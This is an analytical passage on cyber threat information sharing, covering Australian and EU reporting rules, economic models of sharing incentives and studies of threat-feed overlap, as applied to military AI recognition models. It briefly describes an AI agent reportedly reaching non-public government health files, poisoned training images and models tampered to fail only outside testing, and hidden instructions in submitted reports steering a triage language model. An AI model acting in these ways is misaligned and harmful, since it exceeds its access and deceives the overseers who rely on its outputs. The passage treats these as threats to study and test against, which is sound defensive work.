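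Australia's Parliament did not mention AI, but its definition of an incident includes the discovery of unexpected vulnerabilities in "a computer, computer data or a computer program". Poisoned training pictures are computer data, and a model is arguably a program. However, the vulnerability must be one that could lead to a cyber incident, such as unauthorised access to a system. It is therefore as doubtful in Australia as in the United States that a detector that misses patterned roofs would qualify.

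Australian officials also try to tell companies how their reports were used. Stephanie Crowe, who heads ASD's cyber security centre, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge* that companies sometimes get no feedback on how government used their information or how valuable it was. She calls better feedback "a really important part of building trust". Feedback could also improve later reports about AI. For example, if ASD told a satellite company that its report was useless without the camera angle, the company's engineers would record the angle next time.

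ASD publishes more results than the other bodies described here. *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency warned organisations of possible attacks more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before. More than 1,100 of the warnings drew on declassified intelligence. They helped victims find over 360 incidents. One alert about flaws in web hosting software went to 340 organisations and helped confirm more than 60 incidents.

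ASD does not report how many attacks its warnings prevented or how many recipients acted on them. The growth can't be credited to the limited-use rule, since many warnings start from the agency's own intelligence. Some recipients may not believe the warnings. ASD now gives people a way to check that a caller is genuine, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2023 that some organisations had mistaken its warnings for scams.

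The agency's latest report is mainly about AI, which it treats mostly as a tool for attackers. In the foreword, the defence minister, Richard Marles, also mentions threats from AI agents acting in unintended ways. The month before, the prime minister had said that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government health statistics portal, although Martin notes that security researchers have questioned the prime minister's description. In such a case, the victim's logs are in Australia and the developer's are in the United States, and Australia's limited-use rule would not oblige the developer to share anything.

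### Voluntary and compulsory exchange

Compulsory rules bring in reports from companies that would never join a sharing group. They also set deadlines, so an authority can notice, for example, that three ground stations had trouble in the same week. But a company has good reason to report only what the form requires when the authority reading it can fine the company. NIS2 tries to reduce the fear of penalties by stating that reporting alone does not increase a company's liability, though the authority may still act on any poor security that the report reveals.

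Thresholds also discourage early reports. If an onboard filter wrongly discards a few clear pictures, the satellite's operator has suffered no severe disruption and does not have to tell anyone. By the time the loss is large enough to report, an attacker may have been hiding an airfield for months.

A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that organisations will do so. Australian government bodies must report significant incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), yet only 35% said they had reported at least half of the incidents they saw in 2024, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's cyber posture shows progress*. Some of the unreported incidents were probably too minor to fall under the duty. But ASD complained that the share of bodies reporting "remained low", according to Cyber Daily, and said that fewer or poorer reports make it harder for the agency to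 help.

Voluntary exchange can bring in suspicions, near misses and test results that no reporting threshold would capture. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, told the conference where Crowe spoke that he wants to share more with industry, even when confidence is lower, so that companies can adjust their products and send back what they find. A company might, for example, tell a trusted analyst about a hunch that a detector behaves oddly near one airfield, but would not put it in a formal notice to a regulator.

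Participation is the weak point, because voluntary groups depend on members with time and something to contribute. NATO asks for a balanced contribution, and the EU Space ISAC's 2024 rules allow it to remove a member that attends only the annual meeting and takes part in nothing else for a year. These conditions discourage companies that only want to receive information, but they also discourage the labelling company, which may detect one serious attack in ten years. Its report on that attack could matter to every air force that trains its AI on the same images.

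Australia uses both methods. Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure have had to report ransomware payments. IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC* describes both this duty and the limited-use rule. A separate law restricts how officials may use the compulsory reports. An Australian drone maker that paid a ransom and then found altered training pictures could therefore report the payment as required and volunteer the pictures to ASD under the limited-use rule. ASD could warn other Australian companies at once, but someone would have to check the export rules before it sent the pictures themselves to an American or British company.

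## Whether sharing works: incentives and measured effects

A drone maker that voluntarily shares altered training images with the Australian Signals Directorate spends staff time and risks its reputation, while most of the benefit goes to other companies, including competitors. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 2000s, and researchers have since measured how much attacker activity appears in shared threat information. Nearly all of these measurements concern ordinary computer networks.

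### A report that helps everyone except its author

Suppose six companies use the same recognition model and one of them finds a flaw. A useful report costs that company 3 units: 1 for its engineers' time, 1 for the risk of a lawsuit and 1 for the risk that customers hear of the flaw. The report saves each of the other five companies 1 unit. The group as a whole gains 2, but the reporting company loses 3, so a company that considers only its own finances won't report the flaw.

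Yet the same company would be better off if everybody reported. If each of the six finds and reports one such flaw a year, each loses 3 by reporting, gains 5 from the others' reports and ends up 2 ahead. A company that stays silent while the others report ends up 5 ahead. All six therefore have a reason to stay silent, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

Governments and sharing bodies can change the sum in several ways:

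| Arrangement | Author's result | Savings of the other five | Group's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5 | +2 |
| Protection from lawsuits | −2 | 5 | +3 |
| Anonymity that removes no useful detail | −2 | 5 | +3 |
| Both protections, plus intelligence worth 2 | +1 | 5 | +6, before the government's costs |
| Compulsory report, with a penalty of 4 for silence | −3, instead of −4 | 5 | +2 |

Legal protection like that in the US 2015 Act removes only part of the author's loss from reporting. Anonymity removes another part, but if officials have to delete the model's version and the camera angle to protect the author's identity, each reader might save 0.3 instead of 1. The five readers would then save a total of 1.5 while the author still loses 2, so the group would have been better off without the report.

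Access to intelligence affects a company's decision to report only if it must report to get that access. A programme that sends the same warnings to every member rewards companies for joining, whether or not they report. NATO's demand for a "balanced share" of information comes closer to making reporting a condition of access.

A legal duty to report penalizes companies that stay silent but does not reduce the cost of reporting. A company that faces a penalty of 4 will pay 3 to report, but it may look for the shortest report the rules accept. If that report costs 1 and saves each of the others only 0.1, the duty costs the group more than it saves.

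Whether a report is worth writing also depends on how many companies can use it. A warning about a malicious address may help thousands. A weakness in a drone's detector may concern only two other companies, so reporting it is worth the cost only if each of them saves a lot. That is possible if the warning spares them a failed mission or months of repeated flight tests.

### Two economic models

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. One company spends *x* and would lose *L* in a break-in. The chance of a break-in, *P*, falls as the company spends more and as it learns more from its partner, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. What it learns, *y*, is the partner's spending multiplied by the share of security information the partner passes on. The company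 picks the *x* that minimises its total expected cost, *P*(*x*, *y*)·*L* + *x*, so it stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly a dollar.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of a partner's information protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. If two companies would each spend $10 alone and each shares half of what it knows, each spends about $6.70 and receives the equivalent of $3.30 from the other, so both are as secure as before for two-thirds of the money.

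Under other assumptions, sharing can make the companies either more or less secure. In one of the paper's formulas, a company with 100 to lose that receives information worth 1 cuts its security spending from 9 to about 6.1, and its chance of a break-in still falls from 10% to about 7%. In another, it cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company benefits in both cases because its total cost falls. An air force that flies with the company's software might still be worse off, because the formula counts only the company's losses and not the air force's losses from a failed mission.

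When two companies can each choose how much to share, the model's only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. This happens even though the model leaves out legal costs, leaks and lost customers, which could discourage sharing. A company that receives more information spends less of its own money, and so has less information to share in return.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each company for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the partner could expect if both behaved ideally. Each company would then care about its partner's break-ins as much as its own. To set the amounts, the body would need to know every member's potential losses and how much each member's security spending reduces its risk, which an ISAC is unlikely to learn about a classified aircraft.

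Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two companies that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a company if the information leaks and drives customers away. It can also help both companies, because customers have more confidence in firms that cooperate on security and each firm can avoid buying protection that has already failed its rival.

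If customers' confidence rises enough, more sharing by one company leads the other to share and invest more too. Large companies gain most because they spread the benefit over more sales. Close competitors also gain more than distant ones, because better security makes both products more attractive and lets both companies charge more, which is worth most to firms that would otherwise have to cut prices. The companies still share less than would be best for society. They would share more if an ISAC coordinated them, but customers would lose out if the companies also used its meetings to fix prices.

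The two models differ mainly in how a rival's information affects a company. In both, it replaces some of the company's own effort, but in the 2005 model it also enlarges the market. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if cooperation put customers off instead, their companies would share nothing either.

Military aircraft companies could gain or lose by sharing security information. General Atomics and Anduril would both benefit if a shared fix persuaded the Air Force to buy more uncrewed aircraft. But the Air Force is one customer choosing between a few designs, so a company that reports a flaw could lose the next order to the other.

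Both models include only two companies, so they leave out the government agency that holds the most useful information and may be barred from releasing it. Changing the companies' incentives would not declassify a report. Both models also treat the information as correct.

They also don't account for an attacker joining the group, which was General Garrant's main worry about the Space Force's reporting portal. In the six-company example, suppose an attacker who read the report could cause each company a loss of 1. A one-in-three chance of that happening would cancel the group's whole gain of 2.

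Neither paper tests its model on data from real sharing groups, and both call for studies that would. The little evidence available in 2003 was discouraging. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents told an ISAC about security incidents and about 48% told nobody. ISACs were only a few years old at the time, so the survey is weak evidence of how often incidents are reported to them now.

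### How much the feeds miss

Most measurements concern feeds, the streams of indicators that companies and volunteer groups send to subscribers. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of fingerprints of malicious files, mostly over eight months from December 2017. In four of the study's six categories of addresses, including spam and malware, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. Even for scanners, which probe large parts of the internet and should be easy to spot, the figure was 73%.

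To find out what the feeds missed, the researchers used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records attempts to contact them. In three months it recorded 20.7 million addresses that behaved like scanners. All the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of these, and only about 10% of the most active ones, which had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

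The feeds also contained mistakes. One listed addresses belonging to GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, and another listed Dropbox. A drone maker that automatically blocked everything on the first list might have cut its own developers off from GitHub. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in data from 2016, so the low overlap was not limited to one year.

Expensive feeds overlap just as little. In *A different cup of TI*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared the products of two market leaders, which they could access because one of the researchers was an intern at a customer. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they tracked, only 2.5 to 4.0% of the indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, the later listing came on average more than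 a month after the earlier one, though this average is based on only 44 indicators.

Low overlap is partly an argument for sharing, because each source has information the others lack. But a subscriber to every scanning feed in the 2019 study would still have missed 98% of the scanners. Commercial interests also limit how much the sources share. Jesus, Bains and Chang observe in *Sharing Is Caring* that specialised businesses produce nearly all feeds and have a reason not to publish what they know quickly enough to stop an attack.

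The 2020 study included interviews with 14 professionals whose organisations paid for threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. They worried less about missed attacks than about wasting their analysts' time, so they preferred short, carefully checked lists. The head of an oil and gas company's intelligence team said a network of companies in the same sector quite often had information before the paid vendors did. This is only one person's remark, but it supports the idea behind ISACs better than anything in the feed statistics.

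### What 4,000 volunteers added

A large experiment in open sharing began in March 2020, when a specialist at the security company Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Anyone could join, and its list of malicious web domains was free for anyone to use. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and followed the list for three months.

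More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up to the coalition. It accepted 738 of them into the group that could submit indicators through its main platform, but only 47 did, and ten users made 90% of the contributions. Companies supplied most of the final list. This roughly matches what the economic models would predict, although some of the members who submitted nothing may have had nothing to report.

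The coalition's quality control then rejected most of what the volunteers had found, and only about 5% of the domains submitted through the platform reached the list. To avoid blocking innocent websites, the coalition automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines many companies' detection tools, already flagged it as malicious. The list had few false alarms, but its focus shifted away from the pandemic, and domains containing the word "whatsapp" outnumbered those with any COVID-related keyword.

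To measure what the list added, the researchers checked whether somebody had already acted against each domain when it was listed, for example by taking it down or having browsers warn visitors. Somebody had done so for 58.4% of the domains, but for only 25.1% of the COVID-related ones. The community therefore added most where the threat was new, although its own rules also rejected most submissions there.

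An ISAC could easily make the same mistake with AI. If it shared only reports that existing security products confirmed, it would reject reports of nearly every new attack on a recognition model, such as a pattern placed on a roof to fool it, because those products look for malicious files and addresses.

The most recent and most encouraging measurement comes from *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked program files as security companies analysed them and shared the results. Each file carried distinctive network indicators as a watermark, so the researchers could see who extracted the information, who shared it and whether anyone acted on it. Once companies shared the information, somebody almost always disrupted the threat. But some companies shared only part of what they found, and slow ones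 delayed the process by hours to days.

Galloway and colleagues also found that attackers can exploit the process, and that some already do. For example, many companies run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer. If the sandbox is easy to recognise, a malicious program can run harmlessly until it is outside. Someone who tampers with a model could similarly make it fail only under conditions that a laboratory is unlikely to reproduce.

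### Automated sharing and AI

Automation can remove the slow companies from the chain, but sharing still depends on participants' willingness to contribute. The main American example is CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, the machine-to-machine feed set up under the 2015 Act. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. One reason was that an important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

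The inspector general's figures suggest that relying on a few large contributors is risky, and the volunteer coalition relied on a few as well. The figures don't show how much protection anyone lost. In 2020 the same office reported that the numbers of participants and indicators were increasing but that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information, so some of the indicators that later disappeared may have been of little use. It is unclear whether the volume of indicators has recovered.

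Sharing bodies now hope AI will help them work out what a report means and who needs it, the part of the job that takes people longest. A language model can compare a new report with thousands of old ones, draft an alert and suggest a sharing label. The Space ISAC is trying out AI but has not said how often it finds real connections between events or reports false ones.

Older automated tools often disagree about the same evidence, which is a reason for caution. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence Accuracy Completeness Relevance and Freshness* describes a test of 600 indicators in February 2025. A combined verdict agreed with the service AlienVault on 87.4% of them, with VirusTotal on 79.4% and with MetaDefender on only 39.6%. These differences do not show which service is wrong, but an AI tool that an ISAC trained on one service's verdicts would probably reproduce that service's errors.

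A language model should handle unfamiliar attacks better than the coalition's ten-scanner rule did, because it can process an engineer's description of something no scanner detects. But attackers could exploit the model by submitting a report with hidden instructions to mark a genuine warning as a duplicate. An ISAC could test how the model handles both unfamiliar attacks and hidden instructions by slipping reports with known answers into the queue and counting how many it dropped, merged wrongly or labelled for too wide an audience. The ISAC would also need people to review a sample of the reports the model rejected, because members won't know to complain about warnings they never received.

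### Counting prevented harm

Organizations that share threat information usually publish how many members they have or how many indicators, such as malicious IP addresses, they send. Neither number measures how many attacks they prevented. Suppose a warning reaches 20 companies. Twelve have already blocked the attack, five do nothing and three fix the flaw. If the attacker would have gone after only one of those three, the warning prevented one attack. In its annual report, the organization might still count 20 members warned, or several hundred indicators if the warning listed that many addresses.

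Researchers mostly measure the shared information itself, since they can rarely see what recipients do with it. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, analysed the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of about six million items in the STIX format. A feed that scores well on all four is more likely to help, but it cannot protect a company that never installs it. Geras and Schreck (2024), who interviewed 25 experts for *The "Big Beast to Tackle"*, note that many organisations want good intelligence but may struggle to assess its quality systematically.

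Measuring prevented harm requires estimating what would have happened without the warning. The coalition study did part of this by checking whether other defences had acted first. The Australian Signals Directorate counts incidents that victims found with the help of its warnings, which also comes closer to measuring prevented harm than most measures do.

A sharing body could learn more by sending routine warnings to a randomly chosen half of its willing members a day before the rest, then comparing how many in each half blocked the attack or found an intruder. It would be wrong to hold back an urgent warning for this purpose. But when analysts have to telephone 200 companies and can reach only 50 a day, calling them in random order would give the same kind of evidence without adding to the delay.

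### Which findings apply to AI models

The results on files and addresses should also apply to attacks on AI systems that use them. A tampered software library or a stolen password looks much the same at a company that trains drone software as at a bank. Delays of hours to days would be too long to block short-lived threats like the altered LiteLLM packages.

The overlap percentages do not apply to weaknesses in a model. Attackers can change addresses every day, so two feeds may list different ones. But a detector's blind spot remains until somebody retrains the detector, and two laboratories testing the same model may well both find it. A three-day delay in a warning is also less of a problem, because the fix takes weeks anyway.

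The incentive problem is probably worse for military AI. A useful report can reveal what an aircraft is able to see, a drawback that neither economic model includes, and fewer companies can benefit from the report. But having fewer companies also helps. Nobody keeps track of who reports among 4,000 volunteers, but five suppliers that work together for ten years will notice if one of them never reports anything, and can stop helping it.

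Contributions are also likely to come from a few members, as they did in the coalition. Very few companies can work out why a model failed, and most of those are large developers.

The lack of cases is the hardest gap to fill. Few attacks on military AI in operational use are publicly known, so nobody outside government can calculate how many attacks sharing has prevented. A trial like the one with early warnings would not help much either. If one AI programme in a hundred suffered an attack each year and sharing halved the risk, researchers would need roughly 4,700 programmes in each group, far more than any country has, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

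Armed forces can test how well information is shared without waiting for an attack. With the companies' consent, an air force could have a laboratory find a harmless but real weakness in a model that several contractors use and report it to one of them. The air force would then learn whether the report reached the other contractors, how many days that took, whether it kept enough detail for their engineers to repeat the test, and how much retraining improved their models' performance on images the laboratory had withheld.
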